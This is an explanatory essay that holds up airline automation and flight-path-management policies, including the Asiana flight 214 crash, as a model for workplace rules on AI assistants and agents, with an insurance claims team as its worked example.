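# Airline automation policies as a model for workplace rules on AI assistants

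## What airline automation policies ask of pilots

An automation policy is an airline's written rules on when and how pilots use cockpit automation. At least one large US airline had such a policy by the early 1990s, and the practice has spread since. The rules cover how much of the flying to leave to machines, when to take some of it back, how pilots keep up their own flying skills, and which of the two pilots watches the aircraft while the other controls it. Employers whose staff rely on artificial intelligence (AI) have similar questions to settle, such as how much of a job to give to the software and what staff should do when they lose track of what it is doing. The airline rules could therefore serve as a template for the workplace.

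### The systems in the cockpit

The airline pilot Patrick Smith told National Geographic (2013) that he preferred the term "auto flight system" to "autopilot", because pilots work with a collection of subsystems for heading, altitude, speed, engine power and so on. Four of these subsystems matter here. The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold a heading or altitude, or to follow a path. The autothrottle sets engine thrust, usually to hold a chosen speed. The flight director displays steering cues that show the pilot how to pitch and bank to stay on the intended path. The flight management computer stores the route and works out the path along it, including altitudes and speeds.

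The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation 16-10*, industry advice to the US regulator in 2016, sorts cockpit automation into two groups. The flight director and flight management computer provide guidance by computing the path and showing it to the crew. The autopilot and autothrottle provide control by acting on the aircraft.

A crew can switch most of these on and off separately. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists several combinations. A pilot can steer by hand, following the flight director's cues, while the autothrottle controls speed; the autopilot can steer while the pilot sets the thrust; or everything can be off. Each system also has modes, which determine what it is controlling at a given moment, and a small display in front of each pilot shows the current ones.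 There are many modes; in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1994) counted at least five ways to make an automated airliner change altitude.

What the pilots are doing with all this equipment is flight path management: planning, carrying out and checking the aircraft's path and energy, by hand or by machine. (Energy here means, roughly, speed and height taken together. An aircraft that is both low and slow has very little to spare.)

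### Four practices

The first practice is choosing a level of automation, on a scale from fully manual to fully automated. Airlines have disagreed widely about who should choose. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of US officials, industry representatives and researchers, found that some policies let pilots use whatever level they considered appropriate, while others required the highest level possible in the circumstances. Policies differed markedly even among airlines that flew the same type of aircraft and had the same manufacturer's guidance. Some airlines had started with rigid definitions of each level but dropped them after finding that combinations of systems did not fit a simple order from least to most automated. The group thought many of the differences were reasonable because airlines vary so much in their fleets, routes and culture, and it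 concluded that no single policy would be best for all. Its findings came from interviews, not a comparison of accident rates, so they show that policies differed but not which kind was safer.

Delta Air Lines let crews choose the level of automation but required pilots to be proficient at every level and able to move from one to another. Degani and Wiener reprinted the airline's one-page statement of this policy.

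Choosing a rule did not ensure that people followed it. One unnamed airline that Degani and Wiener studied changed its automation doctrine twice. Managers first wanted pilots to fly the new automated aircraft as much like the older Boeing 727 as possible and to leave the advanced features alone. New managers then wanted pilots to use the automation as much as possible, to save fuel and reduce wear. Later the head of flight operations took a looser view, accepting many levels between fully automated and manual flight, but the company never formally announced the change. Some examiners kept grading pilots by the previous rule. Crews who regularly used semi-automatic modes during descent switched to the full system when an examiner came aboard, and one captain saw no point in arguing about it.

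Under a step-down rule, pilots use less automation, or none, when they no longer understand what it is doing. In the crudest version, they turn everything off and fly by hand until they have sorted out the confusion. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that instruction in some policies and suspected it was too simple. Depending on the aircraft and the situation, it might be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust running. The FAA advises airlines to train crews to go back to the previous setting or disconnect the system before analysing what went wrong. Acting first is sensible because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew works out the problem. Whoever notices the problem should also tell the other pilot.

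Stepping down does little good if the pilot who takes over is out of practice, so policies also cover manual flying on ordinary flights. On average, pilots fly by hand for only a small part of their time in the air, usually during takeoff and landing, and the FAA treats the resulting loss of skill as a weakness that airlines should counter. It advises airlines to permit and encourage manual flying with passengers aboard, at least occasionally for a whole departure or arrival, and with various combinations of the automated systems switched off. The captain decides case by case, based on the weather, the traffic, the crew's experience and condition, and the state of the aircraft. The FAA discourages blanket rules, such as a ban on manual flying at night, as well as fixed quotas of hours unless scientific evidence supports them.

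Manual flying skill, as the FAA describes it, includes the mental work of picturing the path ahead, judging speed against height and solving problems, as well as communication between pilots. Accident and incident reports show a pattern of weakness in this mental work when pilots make manual-flying errors in unusual situations. Because this weakness is in thinking, the finding might also matter to employers outside aviation.

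The last of the four practices divides the work between two roles. At any moment one person is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who checks it and steps in if needed. The pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on. If another job would distract from controlling the flight path, the pilot flying hands over control aloud, with a short summary of what the aircraft is doing, and the other pilot accepts aloud. Where possible, the pilot monitoring handles jobs such as messages to the company. Under the FAA's guidance, both pilots must know the current and intended path at all times and be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. To check the path, a pilot must therefore form an expectation of what the aircraft should be doing and compare it with what the aircraft is doing.

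### Where the policies came from

Researchers were asking for something like these rules before airlines had them. In *Cockpit Automation*, Earl Wiener (1985) argued that the machines had developed faster than people's ability to operate them dependably, and that the industry lacked a philosophy of automation. He thought the equipment's reliability might be part of the problem, because he doubted that pilots could effectively monitor devices that so rarely failed.

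Nine years later Degani and Wiener described how a philosophy might lead to actual behaviour through what they called the four Ps. Philosophy is management's general view of how to run the operation. Policy turns that view into broad expectations, procedures turn the expectations into steps, and practice is what crews actually do. In their example, the philosophy is that automation is just another tool to help the pilot. The resulting policy lets crews decide, within reason, whether to use automatic features. Under the procedure for an approach using the runway's radio beams, the crew first decides how much automation to use, because that determines how to set up the cockpit. The crew then carries out individual tasks, such as tuning the radio aids and selecting an autopilot mode.

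To see how closely real airlines matched this, the two researchers interviewed managers and pilots at three major US airlines and spent about 400 hours in the cockpit on more than 200 flights. Most managers could not clearly state their company's philosophy. As far as the researchers knew, Delta was the first airline to write one down and distribute it. They also found procedures that had been introduced for reasons unrelated to flying. One airline's marketing department wanted captains to stand at the cockpit door and say goodbye to passengers, which left the first officer alone to run most of a checklist that both pilots would normally run together.

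Degani and Wiener's central claim was that procedures derived from a written philosophy would be more consistent, and that pilots would follow them more faithfully. The claim is plausible, and later airline guidance has the same structure. But they offered it as a hypothesis and stated that they had not proven the case for their approach.

In 1996, an FAA team reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group updated that work in 2013, using accident and incident reports, observations of normal flights, and interviews. The group gave automated systems considerable credit for the industry's safety record, but found that pilots sometimes relied on them too much and could be reluctant to intervene. More than 40% of the accidents it reviewed involved some gap in the crew's knowledge. It advised airlines to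 write their policies around managing the flight path, keep pilots responsible for that at all times, and treat automated systems as tools for the job.

The FAA adopted this approach in its 2022 circular, which is not itself legally binding. The circular describes one acceptable way for airlines to meet binding training rules, and the FAA will consider others.

### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. The weather was good and the plane's automation was working as designed. Three of the 307 people aboard died and 49 were seriously injured. The pilot flying was experienced but still training as a 777 captain. The pilot monitoring was a 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing.

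The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes the flight's approach to the runway. Air traffic control asked the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew agreed but managed the descent badly, and at the five-mile point the aircraft was well above the normal path. To get down faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode for changing altitude. The altitude set in the system was above the aircraft's current altitude, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot flying had not called out the mode change, and the pilot monitoring, probably busy with the flaps, missed it.

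The pilot flying then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. None of the three pilots noticed that this put the autothrottle into "hold" mode, in which it does not control airspeed.

Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing and climb away if the approach was not stable at 500 feet. At that height the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots and nearly at the right height for its position. But the engines were at idle and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. The crew continued the approach and realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow. According to the NTSB investigators' slides, *Operational Factors*, the pilot monitoring called "speed" at 90 feet and added thrust. By then the aircraft was too slow and too low to climb away.

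Nobody acted sooner because all three pilots believed the autothrottle would engage by itself and hold the selected speed, according to *Automation exceptions and flight path management* by Roger Cox, the board's operations investigator on the case. The 777 does have such a feature, but it does not work in hold mode. Many other 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know this either. Boeing's manual was unclear on the point, and the training slides left it out. One Asiana instructor had run into the exception several times and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying, but his warning never reached the company's manuals. After the speed fell below 137 knots, 28 seconds passed before someone advanced the throttles. Cox judged that normal approach thrust at 500 feet would have brought the aircraft down safely.

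Asiana was at the far end of the range of policies. Its 777 chief pilot told investigators that the airline recommended using as much automation as possible. In Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*, Cox said that the written guidance allowed some manual flying, but pilots almost never did it. One simulator instructor called manual flying a "big scare for everybody", and thought pilots avoided it because the aircraft would record their mistakes and managers would criticise them. Degani and Wiener had described the same gap between policy and practice twenty years earlier.

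The NTSB concluded that with more manual flying in training, the pilot flying would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the board urged the airline to provide for more manual flight in training and on ordinary flights. Its conclusion is an informed judgement about one crew, and one crash cannot show which policy is best. The board also blamed the automation's complexity and poor documentation, careless communication, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

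In this case, using less automation did not help, because the crew did not know what the remaining automation was doing. The pilot flying took over the steering but left the speed to the autothrottle, which he believed was controlling it. If he had switched off the autothrottle as well, he would have had no reason to wait for it. Switching off both flight directors at the same moment would also have helped, because the autothrottle would then have gone back to holding 137 knots. Instead, the pilots turned them off and on in such a way that one was always running.

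### From the cockpit to the claims desk

Workplace AI can be broadly divided into assistants and agents. An assistant drafts, answers or advises, and a person decides what to do with the result. An agent carries out steps itself, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. One product may do both, so the distinction applies to tasks rather than products. It loosely resembles the distinction between guidance and control in the cockpit. The resemblance is loose because a flight director gives cues for a path or target that the crew has selected, whereas an assistant may supply both the decision and the reasons for it.

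Suppose an insurance company has a team of ten claims handlers who deal with 500 claims a week. An AI assistant drafts the decision letters, which the handlers read and correct before sending. An AI agent pays the small claims. The team has no written rules for using either one, and it has not settled any of the four matters that the cockpit practices cover. Nobody has decided who chooses whether a claim goes to the assistant, the agent or neither. Handlers have no instruction to stop using a draft if they cannot follow its reasoning. Nobody knows whether the newer handlers could write a sound decision letter without the assistant. It is also unclear who should check the agent's payments, and against what.

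There are three views of what a team that uses AI assistants should take from the airlines. The first is that it should copy the practices themselves: levels of automation, a rule for stepping down to a lower level, regular work without AI, and a named person to monitor. The second is that it should copy only the principle behind them, that people stay responsible for the task and treat automation as one tool among several. The third is that flying and office work differ too much for either approach, and that employers should look for another model.

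## The case for using airline rules as a template for AI at work

People who want employers to copy airline practices argue that the jobs have become similar. A pilot who once flew the aircraft by hand now spends most of the flight supervising machines, and a claims handler who once wrote decision letters now reads letters drafted by an AI assistant. Both are still responsible for the result, but they get less practice at producing it themselves, and they are needed most when the machine is wrong. Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, so an employer could start with what they learned instead of waiting for its own accidents.

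The fullest recent version of the argument comes from medicine. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, want doctors to treat AI as a "digital copilot" instead of an autopilot. Seven of the ten authors work in ophthalmology and three in Lufthansa's flight safety department. They do not number the steps of their argument, but it amounts to this:

1. Automation changes a person's job without removing the need for the person.
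2. The changed job goes wrong in predictable ways. People lose skills they no longer use, lose track of what is happening, and trust the machine when they should not.
3. Airlines found countermeasures to these failures, mostly by investigating accidents.
4. Other fields can adopt the countermeasures without having the accidents first.

### Five recommendations

Ong and colleagues make five recommendations and name an airline practice behind three of them. They name none for the other two, on training novices and on AI literacy, though near equivalents are not hard to find.

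One proposal, modelled on manual flying during ordinary flights, is for hospitals to measure how well clinicians work without AI. Hospitals could require some unaided practice, meaning real or simulated work without AI to keep or measure skill. The proposal includes quotas, which the FAA generally discourages for manual flying. Researchers eagerly benchmark medical algorithms, but hardly anyone benchmarks doctors once they have passed their specialty exams. One exception is the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade its images. Cases that doctors handle alone would show whether their performance was slipping and give a baseline for spotting changes in the AI. Hospitals could also track how often doctors agree with the AI, because doctors who almost never disagree may have stopped checking.

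At the insurance company, each handler might write a few letters a week without the assistant, and a senior colleague could score them alongside the assisted ones. The company would then know how well its handlers write on their own.

People who are still learning may never acquire a skill if AI does the work from the start. This is called never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, which is the loss of a skill through disuse. Ong and colleagues suggest that trainees should perhaps have no access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. Pilots learn in a similar order, flying small aircraft by hand long before they fly an automated airliner. A new claims handler might spend the first few months deciding claims from the file alone.

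Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, cite FAA guidance on manual flying as a model for training surgeons, but they propose something milder than keeping AI away from trainees altogether. In their exercises, the trainee makes an independent assessment before seeing the AI's recommendation, then compares the two and explains where the AI might be wrong. They point out that a trainee who disagrees with the AI for good reasons may be more competent than one who agrees without understanding why. An office could copy this with little effort by having new handlers write down their decision and main reason before they open the draft.

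The recommendation on AI literacy is the vaguest of the five. Ong and colleagues want the profession to agree on the minimum that clinicians should know about AI, including roughly how it works, how it fails and where it may be biased, and to update that minimum as the technology changes. The closest equivalent in aviation is pilots' training on the systems of each aircraft type. The Asiana crew's misunderstanding of the autothrottle showed the danger of a gap in that training. Claims handlers would need equally specific knowledge, for instance whether the assistant reads the whole claim file, and that it may cite a policy clause that does not exist.

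Airlines also put crews through whole flights in a simulator, where instructors can safely simulate failures. Ong and colleagues cite a European requirement of 48 hours every three years. They want similar sessions for clinicians in which the AI fails, so that people learn when to trust it, when to question it and when to override it. They also propose unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI during routine work, and debriefs in which clinicians review the decisions they made with its help. Some eye surgeons already use simulation to rehearse a rare complication of cataract surgery, but hospitals often organise such drills ad hoc. An office version would be much cheaper than a flight simulator. The insurer could give handlers a batch of closed claims whose correct outcomes it knows, and switch off the assistant halfway through.

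The remaining recommendation is to teach people enough about a system to know when to stop using it. It comes from the airlines' step-down rule, which the paper ties to one of the pilots' "golden rules", that they must always understand what the automation is doing. Following the rule takes what the paper calls operational understanding. A doctor does not need to know how a neural network works, but does need to see which factors raised a patient's risk score or which part of an image led to the diagnosis. More explanation is not always better, because too much detail can create undeserved trust. For the claims team, a draft refusing a claim should show the policy clause and the facts behind the refusal. A handler who cannot see how the clause applies to the facts would put the draft aside and decide from the file.

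### Automation and agency

Ong and colleagues add a scale for human agency, roughly how much room people have to use their own judgement, alongside the scale for levels of automation. With levels of automation alone, the only way to give people more of the work is to automate less. The two scales form a grid with four corners, shown here with examples from the claims team.

| | Low agency | High agency |
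|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | Disempowered manual practice: a handler works by hand but has to follow a rigid script | Traditional apprenticeship: a handler investigates and decides, with a senior colleague's guidance |
| **High automation** | Automation complacency: a handler approves drafts with barely a glance | Co-intelligence: a handler uses the draft but forms an independent view and overrules it when necessary |

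The authors think organisations should aim for high automation with high agency, and their recommendations are a way to achieve this. This is the most attractive part of the case for employers, because it implies that staff can keep their judgement while the company keeps most of the gains from AI.

The grid is useful because it separates automation from human agency, which people often conflate. Someone reading from a call-centre script, for example, can work by hand without thinking. But the claim that automation and agency can both be high at once is a proposal. The paper cites earlier research on complacency and criticism of protocol-driven medicine to support the two low-agency corners. For co-intelligence, the corner where both are high, it cites a survey in which patients preferred doctors to lead and AI to assist, which is evidence about what patients want. It gives no example of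 a hospital that has measured its staff and found them in that corner.

Formal authority to overrule automation may not be enough, either. The Asiana pilots had full authority to push the throttles forward at any moment but did not know they needed to. A claims handler with fifty claims to get through each week may be free to overrule any draft and still rarely do so.

### The same idea in business

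Business writers made this comparison before generative AI was in general use. In FM magazine's *Business automation lessons from the aviation industry* (2018), the management-reporting consultant Peter Gillespie and the pilot instructor Darragh Owens applied it to managers who rely on automated processes and reports. Pilots confused by their automation sometimes ask, "What's it doing now?" Gillespie and Owens thought many managers were in the same position with "business automatics". Managers had left the design to IT specialists, and the support staff who might have noticed a problem were gone. In one of their examples, an airline's rostering software follows its own algorithms and leaves the company without enough crew in the right place.

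They advised companies to list "loss of control" as a specific risk in every automation project, hold regular "what if" audits of automated processes, and give managers hands-on experience of the systems. Their advice adds to the medical version because it is concerned more with managers' understanding than with the skills of the staff doing the work. On their advice, the head of the claims team should also settle some claims with the assistant and find out how the agent decides what to pay.

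*Who's Flying the Plane?* (Schooling, 2026) brought the comparison to human resources. It draws on "Children of the Magenta Line", a 1997 lecture by American Airlines captain Warren Vanderburgh. The magenta line is the course that the flight computer draws on the cockpit display, and Vanderburgh worried that pilots were so used to following it that they were losing their hand-flying skills. He described three levels of automation and taught pilots to choose the right one and move to a lower one when necessary. Schooling compares the magenta line to the AI-generated first draft in office work. One of the people at risk is a 24-year-old claims analyst who may never have to struggle through a first draft alone.

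Schooling also cites a survey of 2,500 workers and IT leaders in which half of employees said they relied on AI too much and six in ten felt pressure to use it. A company that sells AI-enabled software commissioned the survey, and people can misjudge their own dependence. Still, the pressure they reported resembles the airline culture that Vanderburgh blamed for pushing pilots towards the highest level of automation.

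Those who accept the comparison want to copy different airline practices. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), on software engineering, cites the FAA's advice on manual flying as an example of how to protect the conditions in which junior staff learn. Fast Company Middle East's *We’ve lived through a skills apocalypse before* dismisses AI-free Fridays and compulsory human sign-offs, and recommends simulators for novices, with an expert running the debrief. Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* recommends a "Captain", rotated every thirty days, who answers for the team's AI-assisted work. Every quarter the company would deliberately corrupt the AI's input data or restrict access to the model, and time how long the Captain took to notice.

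Some of these remedies do not depend on aviation. At the 2026 conference of SHRM, a professional body for human resources, its chief knowledge officer, Alex Alonso, told employers to protect the tasks through which people learn, define AI literacy and measure capability as well as output. SHRM's *Countering AI-Fueled Competency Decline* reports this advice without mentioning pilots. Aviation can add detail, such as who takes over and when, and decades of experience in trying to make such rules work.

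### How much of the argument has evidence behind it

*Flight rules for clinical AI* is a perspective article with no trial or new data, so it relies on other people's studies and its authors' experience.

Few people would dispute that automation changes the human's job on airliners, which still carry two pilots. Ong and colleagues mostly assert this claim, though for medicine they add that very few algorithms work independently in practice. In an office, the claim is true only where the employer keeps a person on the task. The claims team's AI agent, for example, may already have taken over most of the work on small claims.

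There is better evidence that the failures are predictable. A simulator study linked higher automation to less attention to the instruments, and in an observational study, doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI after a period of using it. Outside medicine, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies of skill loss and over-reliance, including among experts working slightly outside their own field, but describes the evidence that agents cause such problems as emerging. It is therefore fairly predictable that relying on automation will weaken attention and skill, but much harder to say how quickly a particular team would lose a particular skill.

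It is less clear that aviation has found effective countermeasures. Ong and colleagues state that skill loss from automation is reversible if airlines actively address it, but they cite no study for this. They note that airline passenger death rates have halved every decade. But engines, aircraft and air traffic control also improved over that period, and nobody has worked out how much of the gain came from rules on using automation. Ong and colleagues also cite Asiana as a sign that the problem persisted after the reforms.

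*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) brings together more direct evidence. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew a manual precision approach better than total flying experience did. This is encouraging, although pilots who practise more may differ in other ways. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to make room for manual flying, but three years later a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. Gan and Gan conclude that none of the evidence isolates the effect of the amount of practice on how well people later detect errors unaided. Leonidov (2025), writing from the airline VietJet Air in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, still describes reliance on automation as eroding pilots' manual skills.

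Medicine has already borrowed safety practices from aviation. Surgical checklists, safety time-outs and incident reporting that does not punish honest mistakes all have roots in flight safety. Nuclear power also requires regular practice. Gan and Gan report that a US reactor operator keeps an active licence only by working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. But Ong and colleagues concede that preventable errors persist in medicine despite the borrowing. They suspect this is partly because patients vary more than aircraft do and healthcare lacks aviation's well-funded central safety bodies.

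A supporter could accept most of this and still recommend the airline practices. If employers wait for proof from their own industry, workers may lose their skills in the meantime, and having staff write a few letters a week without AI is a small experiment. This is a reasonable argument for trying the practices, provided the employer measures the results.

Ong and colleagues caution that healthcare consists of many different settings, and that the parallels with aviation are "not intended as a blueprint" but as a source of principles to apply where relevant. They also note that generative AI lacks the certified operating limits that determine when pilots may not use an automatic landing system. Their recommendations are more specific than general principles and include practice quotas, simulator sessions and surprise breaks. But they do not propose how many unaided cases a doctor should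 handle, how long trainees should go without AI, or how poor an unaided result would have to be before a hospital acted on it, so an insurer that adopted all five recommendations would still have to decide such details itself.

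## The case for copying the task-first approach and dropping fixed levels

The three levels of automation that Schooling's article brought to human resources come from a 1997 lecture. Since then, several airlines have dropped policies built on fixed levels, and the FAA now advises against such policies. An employer that adopts fixed levels may therefore be copying an approach that airlines have abandoned. On this view, employers should copy the approach that replaced it, which starts from the task and the person responsible for it and treats automation as one way to do the task.

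### Why a single ladder did not work

Kathy Abbott, the FAA's chief adviser on human factors in the cockpit, wrote in *Some lessons learned about pilots and flight deck automated systems* (2014) that airlines rewrote their policies after finding that their rigid levels did not fit the equipment. The new policies let pilots use whatever combination of systems suited the situation and kept only two fixed levels, everything on and everything off.

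The FAA gives the same advice in paragraph 4.2.2 of its 2022 circular. It wants airlines to give pilots strategies for choosing a combination, matched to situations that crews meet and flexible enough for unusual ones. It says airlines should not rigidly define the combinations as levels, apart from the two extremes. The circular also lists five combinations that airlines should encourage pilots to practise, and this list shows why ranking them is so hard.

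| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot does by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Off | Sets the thrust |
| On | Off | On | Steers, following cues |
| On | Off | Off | Steers, following cues, and sets the thrust |
| Off | Off | On | Steers without cues |
| Off | Off | Off | Steers without cues and sets the thrust |

One combination is clearly more automated than another if it has all the same systems switched on and at least one more. By that test, having everything off ranks lowest. But there is no way to rank autopilot with manual thrust against manual steering with autothrottle, because both have two systems on and they leave the pilot with different jobs.

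Counting the systems that are on does not solve the problem. The top row has two systems on and the fourth has one, so moving from the top row to the fourth looks like a reduction in automation. But a pilot who did this would take over the steering while handing the thrust to a machine. Only "everything on" and "everything off" can be ranked against every other combination, which is presumably why airlines kept those two.

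A crew could know every system that is on and still not know what each one is doing, because that depends on its mode. This happened with the autothrottle on Asiana flight 214.

Dropping fixed levels makes the step-down rule harder to borrow. Ong and colleagues describe the rule as reducing the level of automation step by step, or disengaging the automation entirely. Without fixed levels, "one step down" has no set meaning, so the crew have to know which system to switch off and what the others will do afterwards.

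Office work can also combine automated and manual tasks. A claims handler could have the assistant find the relevant policy clause and then write the letter without its help, or do the reverse. The reverse produces more AI text, but leaves more of the decision to the handler. Any scale of autonomy for AI assistants or agents would have to rank these arrangements somehow.

Levels still have defenders. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2013), published an automation policy that says crews should "select an appropriate automation level for the task and situation at hand" and then keep checking their selection. EASA took this advice from manufacturers' guidance. The policy also says equipment should let crews choose a level and show them which one is active. EASA published the policy eight months before the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported the retreat from levels, so it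 was not a reply to that finding.

The two positions are also more similar than they appear, because an "appropriate" level still leaves the choice to the pilot. EASA had surveyed 151 people, mostly pilots and trainers, and one of the problems they agreed on most was that working with the automation can distract pilots from flying. One of their preferred remedies was to write a separate automation policy for each aircraft type, which would be unnecessary if one set of levels suited every type.

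Abbott grants that levels are useful for communicating ideas about automation, and the working group suggested that airlines could keep them for that purpose. In an office, "the assistant drafts and you decide" is a good way to tell a new handler roughly how the work is divided. Levels cause problems when a rule depends on everyone agreeing exactly where one ends and the next begins.

### From automation policy to flight path management policy

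The other change was to the policy's subject. In 1996 an FAA team recommended that airlines adopt a clearly stated automation policy. The 2013 working group, which Abbott co-chaired, wanted airlines to have a broader policy on flight path management, with the automation policy as one part of it.

The group had noticed that rules on managing the automated systems did not always fit with managing the aircraft's path, and could distract pilots from it. In 2016 the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee added that a policy dealing only with the use of automation can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the automation, when it should stay with the pilots. The FAA later adopted this argument almost word for word.

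Neither body explains how that would happen, but it is easy to imagine. Suppose a rule specifies which mode the pilot must select during a descent. A pilot who selects that mode has followed the rule, and may start to assume that the automation is responsible for getting the aircraft to the right place. A rule that requires the pilot to keep the aircraft on a safe path avoids this, because selecting the right mode is not enough to comply with it.

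The committee attached a model statement only a few sentences long. It begins by making a safe flight path each pilot's highest priority, then says pilots must know the path and be able to fly it by hand. It mentions automated systems only after that, as some of the tools for meeting these responsibilities, and requires pilots to be proficient with them too.

A policy written this way also covers mistakes that do not start with automation, which an automation policy would barely address. The committee's example was a complicated instruction from air traffic control. Pilots tend to comply, and the committee wanted airlines to stress that pilots have a responsibility to refuse an instruction that would interfere with managing the flight path.

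Airlines still need rules as well as a statement of principle. The committee criticised airlines that had listed levels and let crews decide which to use and when. The FAA still expects detailed guidance on when to engage and disengage each system, which combinations suit which situations, and when to leave a system off. Airlines should also cover what to do when a system behaves unexpectedly, and how to prevent and catch data entry mistakes. An employer that borrows the principle has to write all this guidance for its own software.

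The evidence for both changes is mainly experience, drawn from the working group's interviews and Abbott's view of the lessons. The airlines that gave up rigid levels had tried them, so their decision carries some weight, but it does not show that they became safer afterwards.

### A task-first rule for the claims team

Abbott thought the same approach would work for air traffic controllers, with policies that focus on the aviation task and treat automated systems as tools. This example is useful for employers because controllers' automated systems all calculate, manage or present information, so they resemble an AI assistant more closely than an autopilot does.

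At work, a task-first rule would name the result, the person who answers for it and what must be true of it. AI would come in as one possible means. The insurance team could start with a tool-first sentence:

> Handlers may use the AI assistant to draft decision letters but must read every draft before sending it.

Or it could start with a task-first one:

> The handler named on a claim is responsible for the decision and the letter explaining it. The decision must follow from the policy and the facts in the file, and the letter must explain the decision correctly, whatever the handler used to write it.

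Suppose the assistant drafts a letter refusing a claim for water damage because the policy excludes slow leaks. The letter is clear and quotes the exclusion accurately, but the plumber's report in the file describes a pipe that burst overnight. A handler who reads the draft and sends it has obeyed the tool-first sentence but broken the task-first one, because the refusal does not follow from the facts in the file.

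The task-first sentence also applies equally well when a handler drafts a letter with different software or writes it unaided. This matters because "AI", like "automation", is a single word for many systems. Abbott warned that talking about "automation" makes a collection of different systems sound like one, and a company's "AI policy" can easily make a drafting assistant and a payment agent sound like the same system.

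A tool-first rule might allow the payment agent to pay claims below a certain amount. The team could follow that rule for years without noticing that nobody is responsible for a wrong payment. Writing a task-first rule would expose this gap, because the team would have to name the person responsible.

But naming a responsible person achieves little by itself. The FAA expects pilots to have the knowledge and skill that their responsibility requires. Similarly, a team leader who is responsible for every payment needs to see the claims to check that the payments are correct.

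A sceptic could also object, mostly rightly, that the task-first sentence is nothing new, since handlers were responsible for their decisions long before the company bought an assistant. The sentence makes clear that the assistant has not changed who is responsible, but it does not explain how to find the mistake about the pipe. The team would still need guidance on the tool, such as whether the assistant reads scanned reports, which kinds of claim it often gets wrong, and what to check before refusing a claim. The task-first sentence gives the team a way to judge that guidance, by asking whether it helps handlers reach correct decisions.

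### Copilot, employee or tool

If AI is a tool, it seems odd to call it a colleague. Abbott advised caution with phrases such as "electronic copilots". Automated systems are not human, and describing them as if they were may mislead people about their strengths and limits and encourage overreliance.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* made this official in 2024. One of its principles is that the aviation industry should treat AI as an algorithm or computer and avoid human-centred language. AI can perform autopilot functions, but it "cannot be a copilot". The FAA is concerned partly that people will expect AI to fail as humans do, when its malfunctions are quite different. It is also concerned that talking about AI as a person obscures who is responsible. When a system takes over something that people used to do, its designer becomes responsible for whether it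 works as required. In the claims team, a handler could answer for a decision while someone else answers for whether the assistant is fit for use.

Ong and colleagues chose the term "digital copilot" to get away from the idea of a doctor passively watching AI do the work. They describe the doctor as the "pilot-in-command", who stays accountable for the overall judgement, though they add that accountability cannot rest with doctors alone. They want much the same thing as Abbott, an active human in charge, but expect the opposite word to help. Other doctors, Vaishya and Vaish, instead follow the FAA in describing automation as a tool that needs active supervision.

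Abbott's argument is stronger, at least for offices. A human copilot watches for the captain's mistakes and can take over the flying if necessary. An assistant that drafts letters does not check the handler's reasoning unless someone has set it up to do so. A handler who takes the word "copilot" seriously could assume the assistant is making that check when it is not.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether such labels change behaviour. The researchers gave 1,261 managers in human resources and finance a set of documents to review, with errors planted in them. They told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool, some that they came from an AI employee and the rest that they came from a human employee. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the AI employee was called ALEX-3 and the human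 one Alex. It also quotes Wiles on why a label might matter: people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but "if you were to start calling your spreadsheet Steve", you might come to think that Steve had made it.

Across the whole sample, the labels had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But among the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts, the "AI employee" label reduced the errors they caught by about 16% compared with the "AI tool" label, and increased requests for further review by about 44%. These managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

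This effect calls for some caution because it shows up in a quarter of the sample but not in the whole. Organisations that put AI on their charts also tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance, so something else about them could explain why their managers responded to the label. Still, these are the workplaces where "AI employee" is more than a figure of speech. Employers may also gain little from treating agents as employees, which did not increase adoption of AI in the experiment, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*.

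Another set of experiments seems to point the other way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants considered a two-member team that had made a mistake processing bank loans, with no indication of which member was at fault. They rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was a person.

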